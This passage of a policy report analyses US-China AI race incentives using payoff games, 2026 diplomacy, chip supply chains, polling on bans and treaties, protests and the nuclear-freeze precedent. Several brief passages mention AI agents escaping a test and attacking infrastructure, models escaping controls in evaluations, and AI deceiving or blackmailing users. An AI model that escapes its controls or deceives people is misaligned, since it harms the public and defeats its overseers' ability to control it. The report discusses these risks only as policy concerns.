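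Penalties can also deter racing. In the first game, racing always earns a country one extra point, so a penalty for racing works if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1. If inspectors detect 95% of violations, a penalty of 1.1 is enough. If they detect 20%, the penalty must exceed 5, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

It is hard to see who would punish the United States and China if both were racing. A more realistic penalty would fall only on a country that raced alone. An expected penalty of 2 would reduce the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, which would turn the first game into the second. The two governments would still have to trust each other, but neither would have a reason to break the agreement if the other kept it.

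### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the second game is the real one. They are answering people who want an American project to build superintelligence on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Those people assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and reply that they make a race self-defeating, because the winner would have to survive three dangers:

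- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its deterrent and might attack before it was finished. If spies could steal the research, the rival could keep pace. If they couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for anyone to catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to develop methods of control.
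- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

If leaders understood these dangers, a government would break an agreement only because it feared that the other side was breaking it. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, and that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". In their example, a government scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This assumes that their table lists the column player's score first, as their argument requires. With those scores, each government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

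Katzke and Futerman also explain why a treaty on superintelligence might succeed where other arms treaties have failed. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal enough to help an enemy. The problem is worst when a technology is widespread in the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman consider a treaty on all AI infeasible. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see without inspectors entering military sites.

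They concede that this would change if developers could train across scattered sites or with much less computation. Developers have made progress on both since 2024, which weakens the claim that a project would be easy to spot.

### What leaders believe

The main objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is that leaders act on the payoffs they perceive. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. The government thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as extinction. Racing then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so the government races.

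Inspections would reverse that decision only if they reduced the 20% to below 10%. A government that was 99% sure of its control methods would want the figure below 1%, which no inspector could promise. Overconfidence about control would therefore make accidents more likely and verification much harder.

American officials often talk as if they were in the first game, as in Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI "WINS". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States could hold back for a while without being overtaken, but his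 belief also makes the race look easier to win.

Distrust affects the Chinese side too. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each side sees the other's interest in talks as weakness, neither is likely to become 50% confident of the other's restraint.

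A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Most citizens would fear the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe, but a ruler who expected to control the system might want that power. Their model also leaves out the companies, which could profit from a race that was bad for both countries. Even if neither government needed threats to restrain the other, both would still need penalties to restrain developers at home.

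Governments sometimes change their beliefs about an arms race. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only make both countries build more missiles. Kosygin rejected the idea that a purely defensive weapon could be harmful. Five years later, after talks, technical evidence and cost had changed the Soviet view, the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Many AI researchers think governments have less than five years to act on superintelligence.

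### The September dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials then planned talks for September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) calls them the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The Biden administration held a single round in Geneva in 2024.

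Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the preparations for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported. After the visit the White House announced two results in a fact sheet, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes:

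- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The fact sheet does not define "incident", and since "SI" covers all AI, the word could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to an attack on a power grid.

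The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose agents escaped from an American test, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, but this time shut down hospitals in Shanghai. Before the Chinese government decided how to respond, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would be much less useful for checking whether each country was showing restraint, because each government would choose what to report, and one with a secret project would keep quiet about its accidents.

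By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. A seven-week delay is not unusual, since the United States and the Soviet Union took ten weeks to open their hotline after agreeing on it in June 1963. But neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced a start since mid-November. Even a working line could go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

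Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. Shared tests could do more for a treaty than a hotline. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same experiment and both saw a model escape its controls, their leaders might conclude that winning the race was worth less than they had thought. That would move them from the first game towards the second.

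### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

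Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026) reported that he had made a similar appeal in Washington. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

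The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen he had opposed any "globalist" regulation. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. A treaty run at first by the United States and China alone, as in the MIRI draft, might therefore suit him better than one run by the UN.

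Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement, in an interview with CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it:

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military use, including a ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles |
| AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Only major actions, which he did not define |
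| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Perhaps only the decision to begin an operation |

These differences would matter in a war, because under the third version a general could order an attack and then let AI choose every target. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each decision or just watching a screen. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because the same weapon can operate with or without human approval.

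VOA noted that the 2026 understanding is unwritten. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding seems broader, but outsiders know much less about its terms.

### What was binding

None of the results of 2026 appears to bind either government.

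| Result | Public evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | White House fact sheet | What the two sides should try to agree on |
| Incident channel | Statements by both governments | What counts as an incident, and when the channel will start |
| Action plan | Chinese account of the summit | Whether it will mention AI |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | All of the contents |
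| Human control of military decisions | Bessent's interview | The wording, and whether China describes it in the same way |

A spoken promise can occasionally bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that the promise was binding. But Ihlen had answered a specific request and written down his reply, so the judges knew what he had promised. For Shenzhen, the public has only Bessent's paraphrases, which don't show that either president meant to accept a legal duty.

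Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the understanding in writing there, but tariffs would take up some of their attention, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Their friendship is also a weak basis for a long agreement. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029.

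### What China proposes

China's government began proposing international rules for AI well before the 2026 talks. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk. It supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It also declared that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off other countries' supplies.

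A second official text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, has 13 points. Most are about spreading the technology, through measures such as computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and help for developing countries. Safety is one subject among many. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based there.

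Neither text limits training, requires foreign inspections of developers or provides penalties. Xi's wish to keep AI under human control is also compatible with a race, because a government that trusts its engineers can keep developing more capable AI while promising to control it. Chinese official guidance on AI safety does list a future loss of control among the risks, which gives negotiators a starting point.

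In 2026, Xi emphasized access to AI more than limits on it. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. Later, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform.

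These proposals would be hard to combine with a ban on superintelligence. A treaty would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models, though Chinese companies could still share weaker ones. A council of only two powers would also contradict Xi's claim that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", although it would give China a veto it wouldn't have in a larger body.

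The two governments disagree about where to negotiate as well as what the rules should be. Chinese leaders want the UN to have a central role, while the Trump administration rejects that and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Both have accepted direct talks, so a bilateral agreement is the most likely first step, but neither has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

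### Pax Silica and the chip suppliers

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US State Department announced a declaration by members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the AI industry needs, according to VOA. They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion".

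Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that AI should benefit all humanity. According to VOA's summary of her remarks, she said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming "closed, exclusive groupings". The summary closely matches the language of the 2023 initiative. When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it said the group did not aim to isolate any country.

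The declaration doesn't restrict what the signatories may build. If they used their control of supplies to punish China alone, a treaty could become less attractive to China. Suppose that in the first game China expects a penalty of 1.5 for racing and the United States expects none. China then does better to hold back, while the United States does better to race, so the United States scores 4 and China 0. Without the penalty, both would race and score 1, so China would have no reason to sign an agreement that left it worse off.

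A penalty that fell equally on both countries could work, but suppliers that rely on American military protection are unlikely to impose one. Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are not among the signatories. So far the suppliers have mostly used their position to help the United States. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, after American pressure.

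Taking sides can also be expensive. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

The suppliers could help more with verification. ASML's engineers maintain its machines at customers' factories, so the company knows where the machines are. TSMC has production records for most of the world's AI chips, and South Korean companies know who buys their memory. If both governments could see this information, neither would have to rely only on its rival's word. That could raise each side's confidence above the 50% it needs in the second game.

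This opportunity shrinks as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence, while they tried to build a domestic supply. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but admitted that Chinese companies would then "make them themselves". Tighter export controls may slow a Chinese project now, but they may also leave foreign suppliers knowing less about the next one.

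Countries with ties to both sides could suggest compromises that neither great power wants to propose first. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, and the Emirates also signed the September statement by 20 countries. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives them a place to suggest such compromises, but the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that that summer's meetings did little to bring the two powers together.

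Non-aligned countries tried something similar during the Cold War. In 1962 eight of them, including India and Sweden, proposed that an international commission of scientists monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a test ban treaty among themselves. It did not create the commission, and it still allowed underground tests, which the commission would have helped to detect.

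## Does public fear lead to binding law?

American voters could push their president towards an agreement with China if enough of them cared about it. Many now fear AI, but a person who fears AI may want safety tests without a ban, or a national ban without a treaty. Pollsters have often asked about fear and support for regulation, less often about a ban, and rarely about a treaty.

### The figures Sanders cites

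Senator Sanders defended his bill in an article for The Atlantic, according to the Ukrainian news site Inshe.tv. He wrote that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74% don't trust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that the technology could threaten human survival. All three figures match Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September.

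| Sanders's figure | What Quinnipiac asked about | Answers that make up the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | How important it is that the United States establish "guardrails for AI systems" | 74% very important, 17% somewhat important |
| 74% | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none at all, 29% not so much |
| 73% | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

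Sanders reported the numbers correctly, but each combines strong and mild answers. Only 38% were very concerned about human survival. "Guardrails" is also vague and could cover anything from a warning label to a ban. When Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the danger from autonomous agents.

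The 74% figure on trust in company heads is easy to confuse with an older one. In a Wall Street Journal column, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders wrote that 74% of Americans think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI.

### Whether September changed opinion

Most of the worry predates Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. In late September the figure was 53%.

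In a Reuters/Ipsos online survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points, so the rise may not be real.

Polls on the pace of AI development don't show a surge in worry either. In May, 71% of Americans surveyed by YouGov and The Economist said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The polls used different samples and methods, so the lower figure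 isn't good evidence that worry fell.

The warnings may have made people more attentive without changing their minds. In the Reuters survey, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Without an earlier survey that used the same question, nobody can tell how many already thought so before September.

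### From regulation to a ban

Large majorities of Americans support AI regulation, even when pollsters mention a drawback. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted. A year later, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

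Some survey questions are very easy to agree with. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, published a survey of 2,000 adults in which 76% said companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release. In the published list, that question comes straight after one about AI developing biological weapons or blackmailing users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just read two frightening examples. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks, such as higher prices or delays to new medicines.

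Support for stopping development varies much more with the options a poll offers. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to likely voters, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The firm published the poll the day after Coxon resigned, so it probably did most of the interviews before he spoke out. But it asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

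When the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, gave voters more options, they preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a figure of 64% alongside its Statement on Superintelligence (2025). That figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence.

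| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is safe, or never |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safeguards against no regulation, and against a ban | Voters preferred safeguards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause with a ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
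| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |

The 68% and the 30% are compatible, because many people will accept a strict bill if the only alternative is to oppose it, but choose something milder when they can. According to its headline, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in its own survey that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Slowing development and compulsory testing therefore have a stronger claim to public support than a ban.

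Many respondents also know little about the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly in either direction, such as after a serious accident or an advertising campaign about lost jobs.

### Other countries and a treaty

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that in the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

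The British public also supports a ban less than regulation. In a survey of 2,344 British adults that YouGov ran for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

The broadest evidence of public support for international AI law comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which University of Melbourne researchers conducted with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% wanted international laws and regulation. This suggests that many people like the idea of international rules, but it doesn't measure support for a treaty like MIRI's, because respondents could favor such rules without accepting foreign inspectors, limits on their own country's companies or the possible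 use of force.

A fair survey question about a treaty would include at least one of those costs and specify whether China had joined, because Americans who would accept limits on both countries might reject limits on the United States alone. In the Reuters survey, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. That result is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, although the wording is easy to agree with.

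Public opinion in China also matters, since no treaty would work without China. The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The Chinese government probably faces less public pressure to restrain AI than the American one does, although people who trust a technology can still want rules for it.

### Why majorities may not matter

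Politicians respond to voters who will reward or punish them over an issue. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience. A policy with majority support can still lose a politician votes if its opponents care more about it than its supporters do.

Suppose that 68% of voters support a ban on superintelligence and 25% oppose it. If one in 100 supporters would change their vote over the issue, they make up 0.68% of voters. If four in 100 opponents would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry or own shares in it, they make up 1%. A candidate who supported the ban would then lose more votes than they gained. These figures are invented, but small groups with strong interests often win in this way.

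Party competition doesn't yet make the issue more important. In the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but few people thought either party would handle it better. Someone who wants stricter rules therefore can't be sure which party to vote for, and a party that became known for controlling AI might gain support.

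### Protests and campaigns among legislators

Protests can show that people care enough to act. Stop The AI Race's demonstration on 14 November, its fourth since March, drew about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris, according to La Nación. The group called for a treaty between the United States and China, a much more specific demand than any in the polls.

The crowds were small for such a widespread fear. Coxon's posts had received more than 150 million views, about a million for each person who came to the San Francisco rally. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student quoted by enikos.gr, admitted that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but said enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise. The San Francisco crowd was still larger than the one in September, which Torrez (2026) put at about two dozen people in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in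 San Francisco*.

A separate campaign has a broader base but a less international aim. On 20 October activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the rallies, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). About two dozen people came to OpenAI's offices, some with signs about water and data centres. Unions could supply members and money that a group worried only about extinction would lack, but they might settle for a law that protected jobs and did nothing about superintelligence.

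ControlAI tries to persuade legislators directly, which doesn't require large crowds. Its Canadian statement asks Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists signatories including the Liberal MPs Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former ministers, along with four Conservatives and seven senators. A Bloc Québécois MP signed on behalf of his party's MPs.

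This is impressive support across parties for a demand that few politicians would have discussed two years earlier. But a legislator risks little by signing a statement. The Canadian government has not adopted the demand and has instead backed the voluntary Paris call on AI safety.

ControlAI has had a similar result in Britain. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had supported its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Nine months later, just over 70 MPs and peers, about one in 20, supported the bill that the government rejected. These supporters can keep the subject in debate, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons can ignore them until its own MPs threaten to rebel.

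### The November elections

The US midterm elections gave supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill a friendlier Congress. Democrats won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House of Representatives. Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that the party will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

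Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, then called for a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence, The Standard reported. She wanted these at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". All three are national measures, and she did not mention a treaty.

Even a united Democratic Party would be short of the votes it needs:

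| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a Senate debate on the bill | 60 senators | 6 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 13 senators and about 35 representatives |
| Approve a treaty | 67 senators, if all 100 vote | 13 |

The Democratic Party is unlikely to be united, because its new members range from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states that Trump carried. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes doubts that all Democrats would support 20-year prison sentences. The president would also have to negotiate any treaty first.

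Voters in the midterms were mainly angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran, according to The News International's *Democrats win Congress in US Midterm Election 2026* (2026). Democrats could honestly say that people had voted for a change of government, but not for a ban on superintelligence.

Local votes on data centres were more closely connected to AI. About 45 measures were on ballots around the country, and voters passed about 33 that restricted data centres, according to Landes. Their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. A Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults in March, reported by Texas Scorecard, had already found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with electricity costs and water use among the main reasons.

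People with those concerns may be satisfied if the company builds in another county or pays for its own power plant. Neither would slow the development of superintelligence. Someone who wants a treaty may even prefer a few very large data centres, because inspectors could monitor them more easily. The ballot results are therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty, but they show politicians that voters will act against the AI industry when it affects their daily lives. Campaigners could try to build a coalition on that.

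### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a good test of what public fear can achieve, because it had advantages that the campaign against superintelligence lacks. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote its founding appeal, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped.

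In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That November, nine states held referendums on the freeze, and voters in eight of them approved it. Unlike the votes on data centres, these asked people directly about an agreement with a rival power.

Support for a nuclear freeze also depended on how the question was worded. In May 1982, 72% of Americans polled by The New York Times and CBS News favoured a freeze, but most opposed one if either side could cheat without being caught. A treaty on superintelligence would face the same doubt, and secret AI projects may be harder to detect than missiles.

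The movement had less success in Washington. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate set it aside in October. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 of the 50 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most people who liked the freeze evidently cared more about other issues when they voted.

The two governments never signed a freeze. In December 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons. These treaties removed existing weapons, which Forsberg's proposed freeze would not have done, but they let both countries continue to test and produce warheads.

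Scholars disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards disarmament. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, credits public pressure mainly with bringing the administration to the negotiating table. Others emphasise Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union's economic problems or Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985.

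The timing supports both sides. In November 1981, after huge protests in Europe, Reagan proposed abolishing the medium-range missiles that the 1987 treaty later covered. But the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the protests were near their height, and agreed to the treaty only after Gorbachev took power and the American antinuclear movement had shrunk. Public pressure probably helped start negotiations and shape the American offer, but it couldn't make the Soviet government accept.

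Public pressure also contributed to a binding national law, though much later. In 1992 Congress used a spending bill to halt nuclear testing for nine months and strictly limit later tests. President George H. W. Bush disliked the limits but signed the bill because he wanted the rest of it. Democrats could try this in 2027 by adding compulsory tests for AI models to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. A pause on all advanced AI development would be much harder to pass this way, because Trump and the industry would fight it far more strongly.

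The missile treaty came seven years after Forsberg's appeal, and the testing law 12 years after. If Coxon is right about 2027 or 2028, a movement that grew as fast as the freeze would still be too slow, unless a serious accident or a change of mind by Trump and Xi led the two governments to agree sooner.
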